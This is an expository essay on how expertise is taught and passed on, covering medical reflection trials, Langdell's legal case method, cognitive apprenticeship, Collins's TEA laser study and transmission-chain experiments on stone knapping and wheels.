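Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues developed deliberate reflection, a procedure meant to make doctors check their first impressions. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, the doctor reads a case and gives a first diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it and those she expected but did not find. She repeats this for other possible diagnoses. If she began with pneumonia for Eva's patient, she would have to write down that the breathlessness came on suddenly, which she might otherwise have ignored.

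Trials of guided reflection have had mixed results. Schmidt and Mamede report several in which students who reflected while practising gave better diagnoses on later cases of the same or related diseases. But Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested 186 students and found no benefit from either a short or a long version. They measured whether reflecting on a case improved its diagnosis, while Mamede's group measured how well students diagnosed later cases. Reflection might help students with later cases even if it doesn't improve their diagnosis of the current one.

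In *Effects of reflection and immediate feedback to improve clinical reasoning*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied 87 students on a two-week dermatology course in Seoul. One group spent two hours working on written cases, with reflection and immediate feedback. Another had an hour's lecture and an hour in the outpatient clinic, and a third spent both hours in the clinic. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* reports that the groups averaged 7.5, 5.7 and 5.6, respectively, on a final test of written cases with photographs. The first group's lead is large, but the test closely resembled what that group had practised. The trial also cannot separate the effect of reflection from that of feedback or extra cases.

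A short time in a clinic may not teach students much on its own. In *Dermatology undergraduate skin cancer training*, students correctly diagnosed 11% of photographs of skin tumours on the first day of a dermatology placement and 33% on the tenth. Thirty of them took the test again a year later, and their median score had fallen from 9 out of 25 to 6.

Mixed practice changes only the order of the cases. Students see different diseases mixed together, including some that look alike, instead of studying all the examples of one disease before starting the next. They have to notice what distinguishes a heart attack from other causes of chest pain, for example, because they cannot assume the next case has the same diagnosis as the last.

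Hatala and her colleagues found that students who practised on mixed electrocardiograms diagnosed new ones more accurately than students who practised on one category at a time. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* reports that meta-analyses across many subjects also find a medium-sized benefit on average. In medical imaging, though, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* found only two studies of mixed practice, one with a benefit and one without. Schmidt and Mamede found six examples of mixed practice in the whole literature on training health professionals, most of them from Norman's group.

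Evidence from longer programmes is harder to interpret. Some medical schools let students follow patients in several specialties at once rather than complete one specialty after another. *Longitudinal integrated clerkships*, a 2026 review, reports that these students often do better in examinations. They also tend to stay longer with the same patients and supervisors, so the mixture of cases may not be the reason for their better results.

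### Langdell's case method

American law schools have taught from cases since the 1870s, when Christopher Columbus Langdell introduced the method at Harvard. His 1871 book on contracts contained court decisions with no commentary, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Law School Casebook*. Speziale (1980) writes in *Langdell's Concept of Law as Science* that Langdell refused to lecture and had his students look for patterns in the decisions. Davis (2009) quotes from a class in which Langdell asked one student for the facts of *Payne v. Cave*, another for the plaintiff's argument and a third whether he agreed.

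In *Payne v. Cave* (1789), a man at an auction bid £40 for some distilling equipment, then withdrew his bid before the hammer fell. The seller sued him and lost, because the court held that a bid is only an offer until the auctioneer accepts it. A student who read only this case could infer either that bidders can back out before the hammer falls or, more broadly, that anyone can withdraw an offer before the other side accepts it.

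*Dickinson v. Dodds* (1876) concerned the sale of a house, not an auction. The owner offered to sell and promised to leave the offer open until Friday morning. On Thursday, the buyer heard from someone else that the owner was selling to another person. He hurried to accept before the deadline, but the court held that there was no contract. The decision supports the broader rule and also shows that a promise to keep an offer open is not binding if the other side has given nothing in return.

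*Byrne v. Van Tienhoven* (1880) seems to contradict the rule. A firm in Cardiff posted an offer of tinplate to a firm in New York, and a week later posted a letter withdrawing it. The New York firm telegraphed its acceptance before the second letter arrived. The sellers lost, even though they had posted the withdrawal before the buyers accepted, because the buyers did not yet know about it.

The student can now go back to the earlier cases and notice that the other side knew about the withdrawal in both, which she had no reason to check before. The bidder had announced his change of mind in the auction room, and the house buyer had heard the news before he tried to accept. She revises her rule to say that people can withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, but only if the other side knows. Like Gick and Holyoak's students with their two stories, she has found what several cases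 share, and she has also used a case with a different outcome to correct her first attempt.

### What the case method leaves out

Supporters of the case method say that it gives students practice in arguing, as lawyers do, about whether an old decision applies to a new dispute. Miller and Garretson (2009) defended it in *Preserving Law School's Signature Pedagogy and Great Subjects*, after the Carnegie Foundation, an American organisation that studies education, published a critical report in 2007.

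That report, *Educating Lawyers*, did credit the method with teaching students to "think like lawyers", as Slaw's *What is the Carnegie Report and why does it matter* (2014) explains. Its main complaint was that law schools relied too heavily on the method. In a passage that Inside Higher Ed quotes, the report says that the method leaves out applying legal conclusions to real situations with "full-dimensional people", and that classes usually treat questions of justice as an afterthought.

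In *Dickinson v. Dodds*, the judge has already reduced the dispute to the facts that mattered in court. A lawyer's client is more likely to arrive with a pile of letters and a grievance. The lawyer has to find out what happened, decide which facts matter and perhaps advise the client not to sue. A student can read hundreds of decisions without practising any of these tasks.

Critics also complain that the method is slow. A textbook could state the rule about withdrawing offers in one sentence, and Langdell himself later published a summary of the doctrines in his contract cases, according to *Langdell and Legal Doctrine*. But the Carnegie researchers thought students picked up legal thinking fast. Wegner (2011), in *The Carnegie Foundation's Educating Lawyers*, lists "rapid socialization" into its standards as their first observation. The critics and the researchers may both be right, since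 a student can quickly learn to argue from cases but take a long time to learn the rules of contract law.

The evidence on either side is thin. The Carnegie researchers did their fieldwork at 16 law schools in 1999–2000 (Carnegie Foundation, *Legal Education Study*). These schools relied heavily on the same method, so the observations cannot show whether students would have reasoned better or worse if they had learned the rules first. The foundation had published an earlier study of the case method in 1914 (Maxeiner, 2007). Medicine at least has controlled trials, though most are small and test students soon after they practise.

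### Patients and court decisions compared

Three decisions were enough to work out a rule about offers partly because the judges had selected the relevant facts and given their reasons. A published decision is therefore more like a worked example than a labelled photograph. Nobody has picked out a patient's relevant symptoms in advance, and the same disease can look quite different in two people, so medical trainees need many cases of each disease, including unusual ones.

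The two professions also differ in how learners find out they are wrong. A blood test or scan may settle a diagnosis, but a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went elsewhere. A law student's teacher challenges her immediately, but no comparable test can settle a legal argument, and even experienced judges disagree.

Medical students learn a great deal of theory along with their cases, and Woods's experiments suggest that this is worthwhile. Langdell's book left students to find the rules themselves, but he later summarized the rules for anyone who wanted them.

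Courts already pass on examples in writing between people who each see only part of the whole. The judge in *Byrne v. Van Tienhoven* had never met the judges who decided *Payne v. Cave* 91 years earlier. But he had spent years practising law, so his ability to use old decisions does not show that reading them could replace that training. Illness scripts raise the same problem. The pneumonia script above has fewer than 400 characters, which would fit within the limit Ought considered for its workers, but a worker who had never heard crackles in a chest would not know what to listen for.

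## Apprenticeship and what guided practice adds

A medical student learns what crackles in a chest sound like when a doctor hands her a stethoscope and shows her where to listen. If she puts it in the wrong place, the doctor can move it. A set of examples cannot correct her like this, because whoever chose them had not yet seen her mistakes. Apprentices get such help throughout their training, along with real work to practise on and someone to answer their questions. Researchers have studied this kind of guided practice in classrooms, tailors' shops and physics laboratories.

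### The six methods of cognitive apprenticeship

An apprentice carpenter can watch a cabinet being built, but a pupil who watches someone read sees very little of how it is done. In 1989, Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed a way of teaching they called cognitive apprenticeship, in which teachers and pupils make their thinking visible to one another. (Allan Collins, a cognitive scientist, is not the Harry Collins who classified tacit knowledge.) *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Holum, 1991) explained the idea to schoolteachers. Of the approach's six methods, modelling, coaching and scaffolding are mainly the teacher's job.

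Modelling means doing the task in front of the learner while thinking aloud. The National Academies' *Modeling Expertise* describes how the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld did this with the problem of how reversing the order of a polynomial's coefficients changes its roots, the values of *x* that make the polynomial zero. Schoenfeld tried quadratic equations, saw nothing useful in their roots and moved on to simpler equations. For example, 2*x* − 6 is zero when *x* is 3, and the reversed version, −6*x* + 2, is zero when *x* is 1/3. Each root is 1 divided by the other, which is the general pattern.

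A printed solution would probably leave out the failed attempt with quadratics. But even students who heard the teacher give up on those roots could not tell how he knew they were not worth pursuing. He had shown them his strategy but not the knowledge of patterns he needed to use it.

Coaching means watching the learner do the task and responding with hints, reminders or corrections. *Cognitive Apprenticeship and Instructional Technology* (Collins, 1989) gives the example of a computer coach that Burton and Brown built for an arithmetic game. A player spins three numbers, combines them using two different operations and moves the resulting number of squares. If she lands on a multiple of ten, she jumps ahead ten squares. Children tend to settle into a habit, such as always making the largest number they can.

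Suppose a girl on square 33 spins 1, 2 and 3. She calculates 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 and moves to 42. The program has ranked every possible move, so it can detect that 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 would have taken her to 40 and then to 50. If she keeps missing chances like this, it points one out just after her turn and lets her move again. A coach for translators would not have such a ranking.

Scaffolding is help with the parts of a task that the learner cannot yet manage, such as a hint or a card with reminders. Teachers call its gradual withdrawal fading. Leaving steps out of worked examples is a simple form of fading.

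The learner does most of the work in the other three methods. In articulation, she puts her reasoning into words. In reflection, she compares her performance with an expert's or another learner's, and in exploration she sets her own problems. An apprentice translator might explain why she chose "drop by", compare her draft with her mentor's and later pick her own text to translate.

Researchers have tested some of these methods far more than others. Shah and Soosai Raj (2024), in *A Review of Cognitive Apprenticeship Methods in Computing Education Research*, found 143 papers that mentioned cognitive apprenticeship, but only 17 that used it to design teaching and then measured the results. Sixteen of the 17 mentioned scaffolding, while only three mentioned exploration. Several reported higher pass rates, and some found the approach hard to use with many students and few instructors.

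It is also unclear which part of apprenticeship produces the benefit. The National Academies chapter concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether modelling helps more than coaching and scaffolding, and that they probably work best together. It also cites research in which experienced tutors often did not work out what a pupil understood or adjust their feedback to it. Real coaches may therefore be less perceptive than the theory assumes.

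### A reading lesson about crows

Reciprocal teaching applies several of these methods to reading. Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown devised it for pupils who could read the words but had trouble understanding the text. A teacher and a few pupils read a paragraph silently. One of them then leads a discussion by summarising the paragraph, asking a question about it, clearing up anything difficult and predicting what will come next. The teacher leads at first to show how, and then the pupils take turns while she coaches them.

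Allan Collins and colleagues reprint part of a lesson led by a pupil named Chantel. Her summary repeated the text's opening point, that crows can imitate a chicken, a dog and a cat. The teacher suggested shortening it, and a classmate offered "they can imitate other animals". The teacher then pointed out to Chantel that the text contained a list, which she could replace with "animal sounds".

When the teacher asked Chantel for a question, she replied that there weren't any in the text. She seems to have thought she had to find a question rather than make one up. The teacher let the group discuss the word "mimics" and then returned to the problem with a paragraph about crows playing hide and seek. One pupil said that crows do things like people do. The teacher praised the comparison and showed how to turn it into the question "How are crows like people?"

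At the end, Chantel said that the paragraph was about how crows play games. This was better than her first summary, though the second paragraph had no list of animals to tempt her. She still hadn't asked a question of her own, but her attempt had revealed a misunderstanding that she could have kept indefinitely if she had only read other people's questions.

### How well reciprocal teaching works

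Palincsar and Brown's *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities* (1984) reports two studies of the method with seventh-grade pupils who had poor comprehension. In the first, an experimenter taught the pupils, who came to write better summaries and questions. They also made large gains in comprehension that lasted and carried over to classroom tests. In the second, volunteer teachers used the method with their existing reading groups and got many of the same results.

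Allan Collins and colleagues report that pupils who learned in pairs went from about 30% to 80% correct on comprehension tests, and those in classroom groups of four to seven went from about 40% to 80%. Scores in both settings had fallen little eight weeks later. In a pilot study with individual pupils, scores rose from 15% to 85% after about 20 sessions. They had fallen to 60% six months later, but one more session brought them back to 85%.

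AdLit's *Reciprocal Teaching* (2021) reports that, in research published by Palincsar and Brown in 1985, 71% of pupils who had reciprocal teaching reached the target score, compared with 19% of those who had individual instruction in reading skills. Practice alone probably does not explain gains of this size.

Later reviews were less favourable. Rosenshine and Meister's *Reciprocal Teaching* (1994) examined 16 studies and found a median effect size of 0.88 in favour of the method on comprehension tests written by the experimenters, but only 0.32 on standardised tests. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, these effects amount to about 13 and 5 points. The experimenters' tests probably resembled the lessons more closely. What Works Clearinghouse's *Reciprocal Teaching* (2010), a US government review, judged the effects on adolescents' comprehension to be mixed.

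Guided practice seems to work better after some explanation. In a review of 19 studies, Rosenshine and Meister (1993) found that results were usually more significant when teachers explicitly taught the strategies before the dialogues began.

### Tailors in Liberia

In a traditional apprenticeship, beginners do work that somebody will use. In *Situated Learning*, the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argue that people learn a craft by taking part in it, starting with small jobs. They call this legitimate peripheral participation. It is legitimate because newcomers have an accepted place in the real work, and peripheral because they do only part of it.

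In *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, Artyom reprints several of the book's cases, including one about Vai and Gola tailors in Liberia, whose workshops Lave studied between 1973 and 1978. The tailors mostly made cheap trousers for men, and an apprenticeship lasted five years on average. Apprentices began with hats and children's underwear and ended with a formal garment called the Higher Heights suit.

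Apprentice tailors learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. A tailor cuts the cloth, sews the pieces together and then finishes the garment, for instance by attaching buttons and hemming cuffs. An apprentice learned finishing first, then sewing and finally cutting. Handling nearly finished trousers gave him a general idea of how they were put together. Sewing taught him how the pieces fit, and therefore why the tailor had cut them in those shapes. This order also made serious mistakes less likely, since a crooked button is easy to move but a bad cut can ruin the cloth.

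So the order of the jobs taught apprentices something nobody had to explain. Lave watched the workshops but did not compare them with others that taught cutting first, so her account cannot show how much the order mattered.

Another case, from Edwin Hutchins's research on US Navy navigators, looks more like factored cognition. When a ship enters harbour, six people work out its position together. Some take bearings or measure the depth of the water, and others combine the readings on a chart. Newcomers begin by taking readings and master each job before moving on to the next, in the order that the information travels. The people who work on the chart have therefore done the jobs that supply their figures, which Hutchins says affects how well the team can find and correct errors. Navigators need about a year to learn the basics, so workers who stay only fifteen minutes could not rotate through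 the jobs.

Apprenticeships can also teach badly. Lave and Wenger warn that employers may treat apprentices as cheap labour and keep them away from skilled work. They also cite a study of construction workers who hazed apprentices so roughly that it interfered with their learning.

### How far knowledge depends on its setting

People who learn by taking part in a particular kind of work may struggle to use what they have learned anywhere else. In a well-known study, Brazilian children who sold goods in the street could do the sums for their sales but often got similar problems wrong when researchers presented them as schoolwork.

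John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon argued in *Situated Learning and Education* (1996) that supporters of situated learning had concluded too much from such findings. The street sellers show at most that some skills from work do not carry over to school, not that school arithmetic is useless at work. They held that how closely knowledge is tied to its setting depends on the kind of knowledge and how people learned it. They also defended abstract instruction, citing, among other examples, Biederman and Shiffrar's success in teaching novices to sex chicks.

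James Greeno replied in *On Claims That Answer the Wrong Questions* (1997) that critics of the situated view had attacked claims it does not imply. He argued that asking whether knowledge transfers treats knowledge as something a person acquires in one place and carries to another. He preferred to ask how taking part in one activity prepares someone to take part in another. Clancey had made a similar point in *Representations of Knowing* (1992), where he said that people who argued against "transfer" were objecting to the metaphor and did not deny that experience of one task can improve performance on the next. He also described cognitive apprenticeship as a way to teach abstractions in context.

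The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since neither thinks that people can use knowledge only where they learned it. But Greeno's wording still leaves the practical question of whether someone who has learned from some cases can cope with a new one.

Allan Collins and colleagues accept that traditional apprenticeship does little to solve this problem because it seldom demands transfer. Tailors, for example, sew buttonholes, a skill that cabinetmakers never need. Collins and colleagues advise teachers to set varied tasks and have pupils say what the tasks have in common, much as Gick and Holyoak's students did with their two stories.

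### The laboratories that copied a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974) studied how physicists learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, in which an electric discharge runs across the beam through gas at atmospheric pressure. The builders' main difficulty was making electricity pass evenly through the gas without forming an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. In 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed the people involved.

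Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a period of working there. Even so, a laser built after a visit often failed, and its builders had to visit or phone again. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

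The articles didn't help, partly because their authors were competing with their readers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the most important information.

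The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. But a third had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and a fourth, in America, had built one with pieces of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

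### Whether anyone could have written it down

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes one detail missing from the laser's circuit diagram. Someone who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

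The instruction "keep this wire short" would have dealt with this. In Harry Collins's later terms, this is relational knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't. But nobody could have written the instruction before realising that the wire's length mattered. A visitor could get the length right by copying the frame, even if neither he nor his host knew why the frame was there. An example that is complete enough can therefore pass on something the sender has never noticed. A photograph or scale drawing might have worked as well as a visit here, but Collins had the impression that visitors could not take photographs.

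Later authors wrote down much more. By 1974, one article included scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory wanted to build the laser from this article, but first phoned its authors to check measurements that the builders were still unsure of. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

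Collins drew a bolder conclusion, that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. His study illustrates this idea but can't prove it, because secrecy and unnoticed details would explain most of the failures he describes. In the case that is hardest to explain, a British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work and the group gave up without finding out why. Even there, the cause may have been another unnoticed detail like the length of the wire.

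*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case that took longer to resolve. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat the measurements. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. Others are less convinced by his evidence in general, and Pinch (2013) questions some of his examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

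### Novices with advice but no mentor

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how far beginners get with plenty of advice but nobody to watch them work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and neither group had human guidance.

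Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, and with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. People with language models did tend to get further through the steps of each task, and Hong and colleagues caution that newer models may help more.

The trial tested advice, mostly in text, and no group had a mentor, so it cannot show how much a mentor would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills better than text. They also suspect that many novices could not recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

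Some of the results are evidence against the need for a mentor. More than half of the people in each group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

### What an apprentice gets besides examples

Examples can show a learner what good work looks like. An apprentice who has a good mentor also gets several things that a set of examples lacks:

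- Correction of her own errors. A page of good translations cannot tell a learner that her version of a sentence with *doch* sounds rude, because whoever compiled the page never saw her version.
- Help while she is struggling. Allan Collins argues that this is when learners can make best use of it, because they are most aware of what their decision depends on.
- Warnings she didn't know to ask for. A mentor who sees a capacitor on the bench can object before the apprentice has any reason to wonder about the wire.
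- Answers to her questions, including ones that no author would have foreseen.
- A well-chosen next task, hard enough to teach her something but unlikely to end in a costly failure. Someone who writes a fixed series of exercises can put them in a sensible order, as the tailors did with their garments, but cannot change it to suit her.
- A view of the expert's false starts, which finished work usually hides. A writer could include some of these in an example, if she remembered them and thought them worth mentioning.
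- Time to try again after each correction, with someone who remembers what she got wrong before.

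## Passing a skill along a chain of learners

Mentors can pass on only what they picked up from their own teachers, along with anything they misunderstood. This matters more when workers last only minutes. If each worker lasted fifteen minutes and had to teach the next, a skill would change hands nearly a hundred times a day.

Psychologists study such losses with transmission chains. An experimenter teaches the first learner, who teaches the second, and so on. To compare ways of teaching, researchers run several chains on the same task and change only what may pass between teacher and learner. The method is old, and *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites 1932 work by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett.

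### Five ways to teach stone knapping

Human ancestors were striking sharp flakes off stones 2.5 million years ago. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested which kinds of teaching help with this skill by having 184 students at the University of St Andrews make flakes like these. The knapper hits a lump of flint, called the core, with a hammerstone. A usable flake comes off only if the blow lands in the right place at the right angle.

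Each student had five minutes to learn and up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one core, and then taught the next student. A trained experimenter taught the first student in every chain. There were six chains for each of five conditions, four with up to five students and two with up to ten:

- Reverse engineering: the learner saw the tutor's flakes but not the tutor.
- Imitation: the learner also watched the tutor at work, but they could not interact.
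- Basic teaching: the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip.
- Gestural teaching: both could also gesture.
- Verbal teaching: both could also talk.

The researchers weighed, measured and rated more than 6,000 pieces of flint, and compared the students on six measures. These are their estimates for the first student in a chain on four of the measures:

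| | Flakes only | Watching | Basic teaching | Gestures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality score | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| Number of usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were usable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Hits that produced a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Watching the tutor was hardly better than seeing the finished flakes, while speech nearly doubled the total quality of the learners' flakes. The hammer moves fast, so a watcher probably misses exactly where it lands. Morgan and colleagues suggest that speech helps by naming things such as the "platform angle", the angle of the edge that the knapper strikes. A learner who knows the name knows what to look for, and can tell the next learner to look for it.

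The estimates are rough. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* notes that only six to eight people in each condition learned directly from a trained tutor. For total quality, the 95% interval ran from 9 to 18 with flakes only and from 17 to 32 with speech.

### What the later learners lost

The advantage of speech did not last, and by the fifth student a hit was about as likely to produce a usable flake in one condition as in another. As the talking chains went on, students said less to their pupils, and more of what they said was wrong. Correct advice about the platform angle soon disappeared, as did advice about the ridges that carry the force of a blow, but advice about the edge of the platform lasted longer.

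Students who had seen only flakes did not get worse along the chain, presumably because they had learned so little from one another. Morgan and colleagues take their performance, about 16 usable flakes each, as the level people can reach by intuition and trial and error. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* goes further and concludes that early flake tools are not clear evidence that anyone passed on the know-how. A chain may therefore seem to preserve a skill when each learner is reinventing it.

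Five minutes is very little time for a craft that takes years to master. Morgan and colleagues expect that the benefits of teaching would have lasted longer if students had practised between lessons. A worker with fifteen minutes for everything would have little time for such practice.

### Planes and wheels that improved

In some chains, people do better than those before them. Caldwell and Millen had people make paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible, or build tall towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Performance improved along the chains even though each person had the same amount of time, according to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*.

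Paper planes may need less teaching than stone tools. Someone who unfolds a plane can see most of what its maker did, but a flake shows much less about the blow that produced it. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* summarises another study by Caldwell and colleagues, in which people could learn simple knots by observation but needed direct teaching for complex ones.

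Researchers in Lille used a wheel to test whether people have to understand a device to improve it. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Each student had five tries at making it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. In 14 chains of five students, the average speed on the last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154.

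After their five tries, the students saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5, so the wheels had improved without the students understanding them measurably better.

Two factors affect the wheel's speed. The wheel gathers speed more easily if the weights are close to the axle, but extra weight towards the top and right gives it a better start. In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters, a little less than the 400 Ought considered for its workers. The theories did not noticeably speed up improvement. Of the 56 students who received one, only six got a theory that covered both factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Those who read only that weights should be close to the axle mostly tried balanced wheels, and did worse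 on questions about the other factor than students who had received no theory. A short message can therefore keep the next worker from discovering what it leaves out, even if it is correct.

### Whether the wheel builders understood

Two later versions of the experiment cast doubt on the idea that the students had learned nothing about how the wheel worked. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that in a version from Lyon, people's understanding increased along with the wheel's speed. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes the other, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The participants' written theories improved over the first four positions in the chain, and better theories went with faster wheels.

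Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were not related to speed or to the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. Everyone in Gothenburg passed on a theory, so the study cannot show how much people would have understood if they had passed on only arrangements and speeds. Asking people to explain their reasoning as they worked, or passing on their best two arrangements instead of their last two, made no clear difference.

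Regardless of how well they understood the wheel, the students could tell which arrangements were worth copying because each came with its speed. The four weight positions and the speed also fit easily into a message. Participants moved the weights with sliders on a screen and never handled the wheel. Högberg and colleagues consider this a poor model of learning a craft, but it is quite close to the position of a worker who receives only messages.

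*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or a new task. Someone who had only copied good arrangements of the weights might not know which one to move on a wheel with five spokes.

### Miton and DeDeo's model

The knapping tutors could name some of what mattered. Miton and DeDeo instead ask how a practice could survive when neither expert nor beginner knows its principles. In the simulation described earlier, a teacher who corrected four of thirty choices usually passed on all thirty, because of how the other 26 depend on those four and on one another.

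Each either-or choice is a facet, written σ, with a value of +1 or −1. Every pair of facets has a number *r* between −1 and +1 that gives how well they go together. If *r* is positive, the pair works better when both facets have the same value, and if it is negative, when they have opposite values. The teacher picks a few facets, which Miton and DeDeo call the kernel, and pushes each towards a setting *t*. The strength of that push is τ, and β is again the learner's sensitivity to clashes. The probability that she ends up with a particular set of choices is proportional to

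exp(β Σ *r*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + τ Σ *t*ᵢσᵢ)

The first sum is high when many pairs suit each other, and the second is high when the learner does what the teacher wants. Miton and DeDeo start the learner with random choices and raise β slowly from zero, so she tries almost anything at first and later becomes more selective.

### A rider with four choices

An invented riding style with four facets shows how this works. (It is no guide to riding a real horse.)

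| Pair | What goes together | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and back | Low with relaxed, high with straight | 0.8 |
| Knees and heels | Tight with down, loose with up | 0.8 |
| Back and knees | Relaxed with tight, straight with loose | 0.4 |
| Hands and heels | Low with up, high with down | 0.1 |

The score for a way of riding is the total strength of the pairs that fit minus the total strength of the pairs that clash. The teacher rides with low hands, a relaxed back, tight knees and heels down. Only the last pair clashes, so her score is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.9. No combination makes all four pairs fit, and 1.9 is the highest possible score. But the exact opposite (high hands, straight back, loose knees, heels up) also scores 1.9, so a beginner learning alone has no reason to prefer the teacher's way.

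Suppose the teacher corrects only the hands. The beginner may settle into a stance with a relaxed back, loose knees and raised heels, which scores 1.3. Her score falls to 0.5 if she tightens her knees and to −0.5 if she lowers her heels. Straightening her back also reduces it. Every small change feels wrong, so she keeps her bad habit.

If the teacher now insists on heels down as well, the beginner is less comfortable at first, at −0.5. But then tightening her knees raises the score to 1.9, and she is riding as the teacher does. Nobody has mentioned her knees or back. Assuming that she obeys the teacher completely, the formula gives these chances of her matching the teacher on all four facets:

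| What the teacher fixes | Learner feels no clashes (β = 0) | Learner feels them (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 35% |
| Hands | 13% | 69% |
| Hands and back | 25% | 73% |
| Hands and heels | 25% | 98% |

The teacher has to choose carefully which facets to correct. Correcting the heels helps much more than correcting the back. Low hands already encourage a relaxed back, but low hands and lowered heels are the only pair in her style that clashes, and a beginner might never try them together. Miton and DeDeo find a kernel by testing which single facet helps most, then which second facet helps most alongside it, and so on. They think a real teacher could do the same by experimenting, though she would need time and pupils. In networks of 10 to 100 facets, a kernel of 10% to 15% of the facets was enough for at least half the learners to match the teacher exactly.

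### What the model depends on

The argument assumes that facets constrain one another and that the learner can feel these constraints. When β is zero, the teacher's corrections give the learner no information about the other facets. With four of thirty facets fixed, she would have to guess the other 26, and her chance of getting them all right would be about one in 67 million. The teacher would then have to pass on every facet separately.

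Some real knowledge can be ignored without making the rest of the work feel wrong, such as a translator's knowledge that a particular client hates contractions.

Even with strong constraints, the practice would not last long in a chain with one pupil at a time. If each pupil has a 70% chance of learning it perfectly, as in the simulation, and mistakes are never corrected, the practice has about a 17% chance of surviving five pupils and a 3% chance of surviving ten. Miton and DeDeo propose teaching a class instead. Of ten pupils, about seven will usually learn the practice correctly and so agree with each other. If the class votes on what to pass on, the practice can last for many generations.

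Sometimes several pupils fall into the same bad habit and win the vote. The new practice is often worse, and worse practices are harder to teach because small deviations from them feel no less comfortable. In a simulation of 1,000 generations with seven pupils voting, the practice stayed the same for long periods, then changed several times in quick succession. After such a change, the old practice seldom came back except by accident.

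If real teaching works like the model, hardly any pupils should narrowly fail to learn the skill. We can't tell whether this is true from the steady decline in the knapping averages, because an average can fall steadily either when everyone gets slightly worse or when a growing minority fails completely.

### Chains of short-lived workers

In principle, short lives need not limit what a chain of learners can learn. Suppose each worker sees ten tosses of a bent coin and tells the next worker the total numbers of heads and tails so far. The tenth worker then knows as much as one person who has seen 100 tosses. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes the general result for learners who each pass on how likely they think every possible answer is.

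An expert cannot put tacit knowledge into a written message for the next learner. When each learner sees only what the previous one produced, mathematical models predict that what they pass on will drift away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected. A translator who has seen only her predecessor's sentences might gradually replace unusual choices with familiar ones.

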